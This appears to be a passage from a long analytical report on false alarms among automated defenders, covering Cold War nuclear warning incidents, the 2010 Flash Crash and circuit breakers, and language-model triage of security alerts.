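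### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified papers, engineers were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live display. Newspapers had instead reported that somebody loaded the wrong tape. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

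NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president. Accounts conflict on what the nuclear forces did. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. The State Department's *TNF* (1979), a telegram for briefing NATO allies, denies that any strategic nuclear unit moved towards a higher alert and says the error was identified in under six minutes. But the telegram also attributes the fighters' take-off to an earlier alert that never occurred.

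Separate sensors stopped the false alarm from escalating. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, and the radar sites reported no attack.

The false data may have almost reached the president before it was corrected. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning President Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, while Kimball dates them to June 1980.

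### Brezhnev's message to Carter

Moscow soon learned of the November alarm. American newspapers had reported it by 11 November, and the National Security Archive considers it unclear whether Soviet intelligence had already noticed the alert. On 13 November the Soviet ambassador delivered a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, which Secretary of State Vance (1979) passed to Carter. Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and was disturbed by reports that nobody had told the president. He wrote that such errors must be excluded, "not 99, but all 100 per cent", which a warning system could guarantee only by never raising an alarm.

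In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, two peaceful sides recover from a misreading when both know that it happened. In this case both governments knew of the misreading, and the exchange still went badly. NATO was to decide in December whether to put new nuclear missiles in Europe, and Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, judged the message to be the start of a propaganda campaign. He wanted a sharp reply. Marshall Shulman, the secretary of state's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the suspicion was unreasonable. In a State Department (1979) memo, he asked whether Americans wouldn't be concerned to learn of a similar false alert in the Soviet Union.

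The hard-liners won, and the American reply in December called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Soviet diplomats answered that they had raised a natural concern and had not wanted a quarrel. Each government knew about the mistake but doubted the other's reasons for talking about it. The model does not include this difficulty.

### The failed chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later more appeared. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless ordered the bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. SAC's screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

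The cause was a 46-cent chip in a device that prepared NORAD's messages to the other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's officers had no screen that showed what they were sending.

Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. The satellites and some of the radars fed their readings directly to each post, and those readings showed no attack. The numbers also made no sense as a sequence, and different posts saw different attacks.

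The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as a protective measure after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was wrong, and it stayed up for several hours. A Pentagon duty officer had called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Under the standing procedure, calling the conference also put the command post on notice to fly.

Three days later, NORAD's engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. They reproduced the error, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The engineers had added a program to catch a repeat, but it did not immediately recognise the error, according to the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

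Defense Secretary Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, explained to Carter why crews reacted to data that NORAD had already questioned. In the 1950s and 1960s, some nuclear-armed bombers were always in the air. Better warning had allowed SAC to keep them on the ground, but they then had to get ready at any indication of an attack, however unlikely. SAC in effect had an "either" rule for this first step, under which one source was enough, but any step towards retaliation required more.

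Brown also stressed that starting engines was a much milder measure than the old airborne alert. It did involve a lower level of readiness, but the airborne alert probably caused less coupling. Unlike bombers that react to each warning, bombers that are always in the air look the same before and after a false alarm.

The declassified papers do not establish what Soviet sensors picked up on those two days. Soviet officials brought up the alarms with American diplomats within weeks. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and start a "chain reaction". An unnamed defence official would not rule it out, and hoped that the Soviet system was as secure as the American one.

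The repairs reduced this danger, perhaps incidentally. Hart and Goldwater report that SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data under most conditions before alerting the crews. This moved SAC from acting on either source toward requiring both, so it would start fewer alerts for Soviet sensors to detect. NORAD also changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning.

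### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

The best-known Soviet alarm came on the night of 26 September 1983. Software at the command centre for the Soviet warning satellites reported one missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, checked the satellites' pictures, saw no launch, and told his superiors that the alarm was false. An inquiry later found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting.

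Petrov thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, which was a judgement about the base rate. He also thought that a real attack would involve far more missiles, so it would seldom produce a reading of only a handful of launches. This was a judgement about the likelihood ratio. He also knew that the system was new and unreliable. None of this came from the alarm itself, which is relevant to later proposals for AI in nuclear warning.

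Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks the danger has been somewhat exaggerated. The alarm had apparently already gone automatically to the General Staff, and there is no evidence that anybody there considered acting on it. If the General Staff had taken it seriously, the country's leaders could have issued a "preliminary command", which makes a launch technically possible but does not order one. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation. In practice this normally meant nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, because Soviet radars stood too close to home to confirm a satellite warning in time.

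Podvig's account rests largely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because almost no documents on Soviet accidents are available. It also appears to conflict with a CIA study of Warsaw Pact writings, which found a strong bias in Soviet doctrine towards striking first. The National Security Archive (2025), which published the study, took it as evidence that the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning. The two views may apply to different circumstances. Soviet officers may have planned to wait after an isolated alarm in peacetime but to strike early once a war in Europe seemed about to turn nuclear.

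Petrov's alarm led to no known alert, so American sensors had nothing to detect and the alarm did not set off a second one. The same seems to be true of January 1995, when a Russian radar detected a research rocket from northern Norway heading towards the North Pole. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators, a failure that launch notification agreements are meant to prevent. The rocket was also much larger than earlier ones from the site.

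President Boris Yeltsin claimed the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase" to confer with his commanders. Podvig doubts it. No disinterested and knowledgeable source has confirmed the claim, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin only the day after the launch. Even if it is true, no account suggests that Yeltsin issued the preliminary command.

Russian and Soviet officers often disbelieved their equipment. In 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran training data to demonstrate the system to a visiting official. The system reported a Chinese missile attack to every higher headquarters, and the army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed.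 Such scepticism keeps the response rate low, but it would also have slowed the reaction to a genuine order.

### RYAN and Able Archer

The Soviet leadership also looked for signs of war that radar could not detect. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, told officers that their "main objective" was "not to miss" American preparations for a nuclear strike. Such an emphasis on avoiding misses encourages a low suspicion threshold. The resulting programme, named RYAN after the Russian words for nuclear missile attack, had KGB officers abroad report on a list of warning signs.

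In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel with access to secret files, completed the most thorough American review of what followed. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) published the board's report in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* after a twelve-year effort to have it declassified. The board described a Soviet computer model meant to help predict an American attack. The model used 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, including reports from agents, and by 1984 it put Soviet power at 45% of American power.

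A figure like that bears on the base rate and is not a sensor reading. Soviet leaders who believed the United States was gaining a decisive advantage would think an attack more likely. It is hard to judge how much they relied on the model. East Germany's head of foreign intelligence was openly doubtful about Soviet computing.

RYAN also seems to have produced the kind of double counting that engineers call data incest. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later described how his station's answers to Moscow's requests for warning signs reinforced the fears behind those requests.

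Able Archer 83 was the 1983 edition of an annual NATO exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and it ran from 2 to 11 November. NATO used new message formats that year, and its forces pretended to move through the stages from normal readiness to general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. A few months later, the Soviet General Staff complained in an analysis that NATO's 1983 exercises were hard to tell from preparation for large-scale aggression.

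The Soviet side reacted more strongly to this exercise than to earlier ones. It flew more than 36 intelligence missions, suspended other military flights from 4 to 10 November, and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. Fighter-bomber regiments in East Germany received orders to arm one squadron each and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness. If the order applied to every regiment, it covered at least 108 aircraft.

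Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, learned of the East German alert on 5 November. His commander asked whether to raise the real alert level of American forces. In a 1989 memo reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, Perroots recalled answering that the Soviet activity was probably a reaction to the exercise and that the evidence did not justify an alert. He therefore did not treat a response to NATO's own exercise as independent evidence of an attack.

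Perroots also lacked information. A report that another Soviet air force had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons did not arrive until December. American intelligence took about a week to notice the suspension of flights, partly because a weekend and a Soviet holiday offered innocent explanations. Perroots wrote that he was not certain what he would have advised if he had known then what he learned later. Gaps in American intelligence may therefore have helped to stop the escalation. CIA officials who reviewed the memo thought that another officer in his place might have recommended a precautionary alert, with serious risks of escalation.

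### How close was it?

The advisory board concluded that Washington might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It had little doubt that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and thought that some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or respond to a NATO strike.

American intelligence agencies had reached the opposite conclusion in 1984. Their analysts called the Soviet war talk propaganda, meant to stir up opposition to new American missiles in Europe. They also argued that Moscow would have alerted more than selected air units if it had expected an attack. The board thought this was far too confident, but conceded that its criticism drew on information the analysts had not had. A critic quoted by Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, objects in turn that some of the alleged NATO preparations have no firm dates within the exercise. State Department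 historians have judged the Soviet motives unclear on the available evidence.

There is strong evidence of an unusual Soviet alert, but much weaker evidence that Moscow was close to ordering a strike. The alert matters more for the theory of coupled defenders because a harmless action on one side caused a military alert on the other, regardless of whether the officers who ordered it acted out of fear or caution.

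### Interlocked alerts or reliable safeguards?

Bracken warned in the 1980s that the two warning systems had in effect become one, and he was concerned with this kind of reaction more than with any single faulty chip. The National Security Archive summarises arguments about the organisations involved by Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, and Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command. Sagan thought that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone much worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. He also accused defence officials of blaming cheap chips and wrong tapes for faults in the design of the whole system. Blair argued that American planners weakened their safeguards in the late 1970s, when they adopted the option of launching missiles while an attack was still under way.

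Others reply that no false alarm has ever led to a launch, and that this was more than luck. Hart and Goldwater thought the United States had been nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because people had to approve every step and judged the data correctly. Podvig adds that the Soviet Union planned to retaliate only after explosions occurred, which removed most of the pressure to act on a warning. Even the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gives this view some support, since American warning systems raised false alarms and nobody launched.

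Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different stages. Podvig shows that a false alarm had to get past many obstacles before it could cause a launch. Bracken worried about alerts, which faced far fewer obstacles. One duty controller could start the engines of SAC's alert bombers within a minute or two. A series of alerts could create the crisis in which leaders take the next alarm seriously. Neither the safeguards against launch nor the human checks on each side's data were designed to prevent that.

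Podvig's reassurance also depends on a policy that may be changing. Since 2020, Russia's nuclear doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch as a possible ground for nuclear use, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive attack by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig does not take this as proof that Russia now prefers to launch on warning, but he thinks a shift to that policy would make false alarms more dangerous.

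### What can the absence of disaster prove?

Missile warning radars have operated since about 1960. If false alarms had a constant chance of causing a nuclear launch each year, 66 years without one would make a chance above about 4.4% a year hard to believe, since a run that long would happen less than one time in twenty. But the record is weak evidence for choosing between smaller risks. The chance of 66 years without a launch is 52% at a risk of 1% a year, and 94% at 0.1%. Someone who began by thinking these two rates equally plausible should now favour the lower one by only about 65 to 35. Over the next century, the higher rate gives a 63% chance of at least one launch and the lower one about 10%. The record is also biased, because a false alarm that started a full nuclear war might have left few people to study it.

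Estimates that break the risk into steps face the same shortage of data. The 2013 model by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler requires the probability that leaders would launch in response to a false alarm, but there have been no such launches from which to calculate it. The estimated risk depends heavily on that number. Four threat assessment conferences in eighteen months is a rate of about 2.7 a year. Suppose that 1% of them fall in a grave crisis and that only those are dangerous. The known incidents are consistent with leaders launching after one in ten of these dangerous conferences or after one in 10,000. An accidental war would occur about once in 375 years at the first rate and about once in 375,000 years at the second.

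The record also provides a little evidence about response rates. American forces visibly reacted to false alarms on 9 November 1979 and on 3 and 6 June 1980, and no known Soviet alert followed. If the number of responses to each alert varies as it does in a Hawkes process, three unanswered alerts are just enough to make a Soviet response rate above 1 unlikely, at the same one-in-twenty standard. The American response to Soviet alerts is almost untested. One Soviet alert, in November 1983, went unanswered, which is compatible with an American response rate as high as 3. Secret or undetected reactions would raise both figures. None of the four alerts came when both sides already had large forces on the move, which is when Bracken expected the coupling to be strongest.

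## What do flash crashes show about automated systems that react to each other?

Nuclear alarms are rare, and much of what each side did in response is still secret. Financial markets offer better records, because exchanges log every trade with its time and the accounts behind it. On 6 May 2010, in what is now known as the Flash Crash, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Many trading firms had safeguards that stopped their systems when prices looked wrong. Many of these safeguards went off at about the same time, which removed many of the remaining buyers and made prices fall further.

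### Half an hour on 6 May 2010

The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulators of futures and shares. It traces the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies and was then worth a little over $50,000. Traders had been nervous all day, and by the afternoon there were far fewer offers to buy than in the morning.

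| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, which had been buying, sell about 2,000 contracts; the price drops about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The same traders trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and add only about 200 to their holdings |
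| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the morning level; the exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price soon starts to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back where it was before the drop |

The fund company wanted protection against a fall in shares it already owned. It set its program to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using human traders and programs that took account of price.

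High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders (firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second) passing contracts among themselves. The program sold faster as volume rose, so it was partly responding to trading that its own sales had set off. If each contract it sold changed hands n times within a minute, the resulting volume would make it sell another 0.09 × n contracts in the next minute. If n were above about eleven, its sales would sustain themselves, as alerts do when the loop gain is above 1.

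The program cannot explain the whole crash. It sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and the other 40,000 afterwards, while prices were rising. Researchers also disagree about how aggressively it sold. The data firm Nanex argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found that half of its orders were market orders, which sell at once at the best price available.

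### Did fast traders cause the crash?

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, used the exchange's records to sort accounts by how they had traded over the previous three days, and classed sixteen as high-frequency traders. A 2014 revision of the paper concludes that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. The joint report drew partly on an early version of the same analysis, so its account of the E-mini is not independent confirmation.

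The high-frequency traders were good at detecting when the buy orders at a given price were about to run out. They sold to those buyers first, then offered to trade at the next price down. On the three days before the crash, they made 34% of all sales that filled a waiting buy order, but 55% of such sales among the last 100 contracts before a price drop. In calm conditions this does little more than move the price a few milliseconds early, but in a falling market it uses up scarce buy orders faster and makes the fall steeper.

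In the published 2017 version, Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether these traders behaved differently as prices collapsed. They compared second-by-second changes in the traders' holdings with changes in price and found no significant difference from earlier days. The fall lasted only 808 seconds, so the test could have missed a modest change, and the published paper does not claim to establish causes. Traditional market makers, the slower firms that also stand ready to buy and sell, did change their behaviour.

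If the fast traders' programs behaved as usual during the crash, testing them on an ordinary day would not have revealed the danger. Each program kept its holdings small and sold quickly when they grew. During the fall, long-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought, but the fast traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000. They could trade the extra contracts among themselves for a few minutes but could not absorb them.

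It is unclear how much this harmed slower traders. Kirilenko and colleagues wanted to estimate the cost to market makers, but the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after their first results came out.

### When every firm's safeguard goes off

The closest parallel to opposing defenders is market makers in individual shares. A program working from bad data can lose a large sum before anybody notices. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because faulty software sent orders that nobody intended. Firms therefore build in data-integrity checks and price limits. If a price moves too far too fast, or two data feeds disagree, the program stops trading until somebody has investigated.

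Such a check is a suspicion threshold for bad data or some unknown disaster instead of an attack. A low threshold makes sense for a single firm, because an unnecessary pause loses a few minutes of profit, while missing a real problem could bankrupt the company.

At about 2:45 the fall in the E-mini reached individual shares, and checks tripped at many firms. According to the joint report, people there then had to decide whether the prices were real, how much they stood to lose, and whether their systems could cope with the volume. Some worried that exchanges would later cancel one of a pair of trades and leave them exposed on the other. Others saw every kind of security falling at once and feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

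That last fear was reasonable, but it rested partly on double counting. Traders were buying cheap E-mini contracts and selling the matching shares, which spread the fall in E-mini prices to the shares, so falling prices in hundreds of shares were not hundreds of separate pieces of bad news. Firms then made the price movements larger by withdrawing. The prices on the screens were mostly correct, but they were poor evidence of either a data fault or a disaster.

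Some firms returned with less generous prices, and others stayed out. Some went back to trading by hand but could keep track of only some of the shares they usually traded. With so few real buyers left, sell orders reached "stub quotes", absurd prices that market makers posted only because the rules required them to quote something. A few shares sold for a cent, and some buy orders went through at $100,000 a share.

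A simple model shows how sensible pauses can produce a collapse. Suppose ten firms buy a share from a steady seller, and the price falls by 0.5% a minute while all ten are active. The rate of fall is inversely proportional to the number of active firms, so with five it would be 1% a minute. The most cautious firm pauses when the price is down 2%, the next at 2.5%, and so on up to 6.5%.

| Fall in price so far | Firms still buying | Time to fall the next 0.5% |
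|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9 | 54 seconds |
| 3% | 7 | 42 seconds |
| 4% | 5 | 30 seconds |
| 5% | 3 | 18 seconds |
| 6% | 1 | 6 seconds |

The price takes four minutes to fall the first 2%, and the last firm leaves four and a half minutes later. If nobody had paused, the price would have been down about 4.3% by then, with all ten buyers still in the market. Instead, no buyers remain, and the next sale could happen at any price. Varied thresholds slow the collapse but do not prevent it. If all ten firms had bought the same software with the same 2% limit, they would have left together after four minutes.

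More firms make a chain reaction harder to stop, just as more defenders do. If ten firms all react to each other, pauses can sustain themselves once each one causes, on average, more than a ninth of a pause at each of the other nine firms, or more than one new pause in total. A safeguard that seems to barely affect any single competitor can therefore be dangerous once a whole industry uses it.

The evidence about why automated systems paused is less precise than the E-mini data. It comes largely from what firms told the regulators, and firms have some reason to describe pulling back as prudent. The interviews establish that many systems paused and why, but not how much of the fall the pauses caused.

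### Why a five-second pause helped

The E-mini's own pause had a better result than the firms' pauses. Many investors leave "stop orders" with the exchange, instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. One stop order can push the price down far enough to set off the next. Before letting the trades go through, software called Stop Logic checks whether a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, a little over half a percent at the time. If so, it halts trading for five seconds.

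Traders can still place, change and cancel orders during the halt, and trading resumes with an auction that sets a single opening price. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reported that the E-mini reopened at about 1,056 and climbed more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

A firm that pauses alone withdraws its own buy orders while other people's sell orders keep arriving. The exchange stopped buying and selling at the same time, so buyers had time to come back while nobody could sell. The exchange could also see the waiting stop orders, which are in effect the thresholds of the investors who placed them.

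The timing strongly suggests that the pause ended the fall in futures, although we cannot rule out from one event that buyers were about to return anyway. The pause did not cover individual shares, and the worst trades in those came later. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. Kirilenko and colleagues also wanted exchanges to make more use of short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening.

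### Halts that remove information

A halt of this kind is called a circuit breaker. The United States introduced one for its whole stock market in 1988, after shares fell by more than 20% in a day the previous October. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends the day's trading (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). The limits in May 2010 were looser, and the crash did not reach them.

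Regulators responded to the crash by introducing circuit breakers for individual shares and funds. On the morning of 24 August 2015, when shares opened sharply lower, these breakers halted trading nearly 1,300 times in more than 400 securities. Most of these securities were exchange-traded funds, baskets of shares that investors can trade like a single share.

A market maker normally keeps a fund's price in line with its contents by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, market makers could not do this reliably because some of the shares had not started trading and others were halted. Some market makers cut back their trading, and the prices of many funds fell far below the value of the shares they held, which triggered more halts. Each halt made sense for the security it covered, but it also removed a price that traders needed to value other securities. The same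 problem could arise if defenders protect themselves by shutting down sensors or communications that others rely on.

### The magnet effect

China's market-wide breaker failed even faster. Introduced in January 2016, it was designed to stop trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. It tripped on two of its first four days. The second time, on 7 January, the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and the authorities abolished the breaker soon afterwards. Wang, Kim and colleagues also judged it a failure in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*.

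Many traders suspected a "magnet effect", in which people rush to sell before an expected trading halt and so help to cause it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares the same market with and without a circuit breaker in a formal model, where the effect occurs without panic or irrationality.

An investor in the model who can trade at any moment is willing to hold a fairly risky position, because it is easy to reduce later. During a halt, the investor is stuck with it, whatever news arrives. As the price approaches the limit that triggers a halt, investors therefore want to hold less, and the price has to fall until somebody is willing to buy the shares they sell. The fall brings the limit closer and makes everybody more anxious to sell. Prices also swing more widely on the way down, and *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang,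 2017 working version) showed that these wider swings raise the chance of reaching the limit.

To estimate the size of the effect roughly, suppose the market is 1% above its limit with an hour of trading left, and its price typically moves about 1% in an hour. If the price follows a random walk, it has a 32% chance of touching the limit before the close. If nervous selling makes its movements 1.5 times as large, the chance rises to 50%.

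The model also fits the Chinese failure. Hui Chen, the model's lead author, advises regulators to set a breaker's limit in proportion to how much prices normally move, but China had chosen a tighter limit than the United States for a more volatile market. A random walk would touch a 5% limit about one day in 22 if prices typically moved 2.5% a day, and almost never if they typically moved 1%.

Chen and colleagues tested their predictions on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As prices got closer to the American limit, they swung more widely, large drops became more likely relative to large rises, and trading increased. This supports the model, but bad news both pushes prices towards the limit and makes markets volatile, so the effect of the limit is hard to separate from the effect of the news. Other research on the magnet effect has produced mixed results, and most of it concerns limits on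 single shares because market-wide halts are rare. *Price dynamics with circuit breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2024) makes a similar prediction to Chen's using a different model, in which investors' expectations of a halt feed back into the price.

Breakers may still be worth having. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare a downward spiral in shares to a bank run, in which people sell mainly because they expect others to sell, and describe breakers as the standard tool for containing one. Chen objects that breakers give false alarms. The American breaker tripped four times in ten days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, but Chen saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working properly. Regulators cannot tell from a price fall alone whether a market is malfunctioning or reacting correctly to terrible news.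 Chen therefore wants them to look for more direct signs of disorder as well, much as missile warning officers check a satellite's warning against radar.

Armed opponents could face their own magnet effect if both knew that a certain level of activity would trigger an automatic freeze. A commander who expected to be unable to move aircraft later might move them early. Moving them early would look threatening and make the freeze more likely.

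### A market without a referee

Cryptocurrency trading gives some idea of what happens without a common circuit breaker. Many traders buy with borrowed money and put up other assets as security. When the security becomes too small, the exchange's software automatically closes their positions. These forced sales lower the price, which can leave other traders with too little security.

On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new 100% tariffs on Chinese goods, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of leveraged cryptocurrency positions within a day, the largest total recorded until then. The tariff news was real, but one part of the episode was close to a chain of false alarms. A token called USDe, designed to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on the Binance exchange while it stayed near a dollar elsewhere. Binance's software valued traders' collateral at the price on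 its own market, so it closed positions that would have been sound at the price elsewhere. Binance later compensated the users affected.

The software had treated a disturbance in its own market as independent evidence that the asset had failed. A reading from another exchange would have corrected the mistake. No authority could stop all the exchanges at once, and an exchange that stopped alone would have left its customers unable to trade there while prices kept moving elsewhere.

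### From flash crash to flash war

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, drew on the 2010 crash to warn of a "flash war", an escalation between automated systems that is too fast for commanders to follow. Brown, Gould and Hamilton also use the term.

Flash crashes resemble clashes between automated defenders most closely in their speed. In the last fifteen seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders exchanged tens of thousands of contracts, while the people responsible for them could hardly have understood what was happening. In both cases, the systems also react to each other. Trading firms that only meant to protect themselves changed what other firms' systems detected. Both sides can also respond to the same event. The firms were all watching the same prices, and two militaries might both detect the same satellite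 failure, or an attack by a third party, and each blame the other.

But a war has no equivalent of the exchange. Stop Logic worked because a single operator saw both sides' orders and could make everybody stop at once. Scharre points out that nobody can call a time-out in a war. Two militaries would have to agree on a pause beforehand and trust each other to obey it. A side that paused alone could be out of action while the other carried on, like the firms that withdrew their buy orders.

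Exchanges can also undo some of the market's mistakes, but nobody can undo a missile strike. After the close on 6 May, the exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40. This remedy had a drawback, because fear of cancelled trades was one reason firms had stopped buying. The analogy is better for alerts than for attacks, since aircraft that disperse by mistake can return to base.

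A price that falls too far also attracts bargain hunters, whose buying pushes it back up. Chains of military alerts lack this built-in correction, because nobody earns a profit by standing down in front of an opponent on alert. They can still fade for other reasons, as when the Soviet submarines withdrew in 1978. The fact that a market recovered in half an hour is therefore weak evidence that two militaries would too.

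The biggest difference between markets and opposing defenders is in the participants' aims. Trading firms compete fiercely and sometimes cheat. The British trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to "spoofing", placing large orders that he intended to cancel in order to mislead others, and American authorities said he had done so on the day of the crash. But Sarao needed a working market to make money, as did every firm that had paused. An armed opponent may want the other side's defences to fail, and could deliberately set off false alarms to exhaust them or to learn where their thresholds lie.

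## What changes when the watchers are computer network defences?

Intruders can easily and repeatedly test a computer network's defences. These defences also raise far more alarms than missile warning systems, so researchers can count millions of false alarms instead of reconstructing a few famous ones.

### What security centres count as false

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers and investigates alarms. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied the nine-person team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has over 17,000 users. Between 2018 and 2022 its network monitor raised 115 million alarms, at a rate of 24,000 to 134,000 a day. The researchers compared these with reports on confirmed break-ins:

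- About 0.01% of the alarms had to do with attacks that succeeded.
- At least 27% came from attacks that failed.
- About 49% were "benign triggers", in which the detection rule worked as written but the activity had a legitimate reason.

The share of false alarms in this log therefore depends on the definition. It is 99.99% if only successful attacks count as real, at most 73% if failed attacks count too, and at most 24% if benign triggers also count as correct. It also depends on whether one counts alarms or attacks, because an intruder who took over a single server through a badly configured database in November 2021 set off about 1,100 alarms. Despite their number, the network alarms could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in those years.

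Survey figures are harder to interpret because they give the share of alarms that are false, which can't be converted into a false alarm rate without knowing how much harmless activity the detectors examined. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024) cites older surveys that put this share at 20% and 32%. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) repeats a figure of more than 17,000 alerts a week at a typical company, over 51% of them false, and mentions studies that go as high as 60–80%. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) applies a stricter test, counting an alarm as true only if it led to an incident report. The centre it examined does not report most failed attacks, so an alarm about a real but unsuccessful attack usually counts as false.

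### How much of the load can AI remove?

Several recent studies measure how well language models do triage, which means deciding which alarms deserve a person's attention. The AI agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026) recognised 97.1% of real incidents and dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. The paper gives corresponding figures of about 85–90% and 70–80% for experienced analysts.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, found much worse results for common methods. They gave AI systems 1,247 alarms, of which 225 came from an attack, and let them search the network's records for evidence. Five standard ways of using a language model each missed at least 40% of the attack alarms. The models often dismissed an alarm because a search had found nothing, although the search itself may have been poor. In a redesigned system, one agent challenges the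 proposed verdict, another judges the dispute, and dismissing an alarm requires stronger evidence. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alarms and passed 18.4% of all alarms to analysts.

Those figures imply that the redesigned system passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alarms, a false alarm rate of 1.2%, the same as Defender A's in the worked case. But 18% of the alarms in the test came from an attack, whereas in Illinois one in 10,000 came from a successful attack. With the same error rates, the system would send the Illinois team roughly 280 to 1,600 irrelevant alarms a day, and fewer than 1% of the alarms it passed on would concern a successful attack. If the team also wanted to see failed attacks, about 97% of the alarms passed on would be relevant, but there would be over 6,000 of them even on a quiet day.

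In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) sets a limit of ten false alarms a day, based on what analysts can handle. His simulated company, modelled on Google's published infrastructure, generates about 415,000 log events a day. Simple rules that look for known signs of attack found 73% of the attacks, but with 4,640 false alarms a day. A language model removed about 90% of the false alarms it saw but also dismissed 31–44% of the attacks. The best complete system, which limited the model's authority and sent the most suspicious alarms straight to people, found 61% of the attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day.

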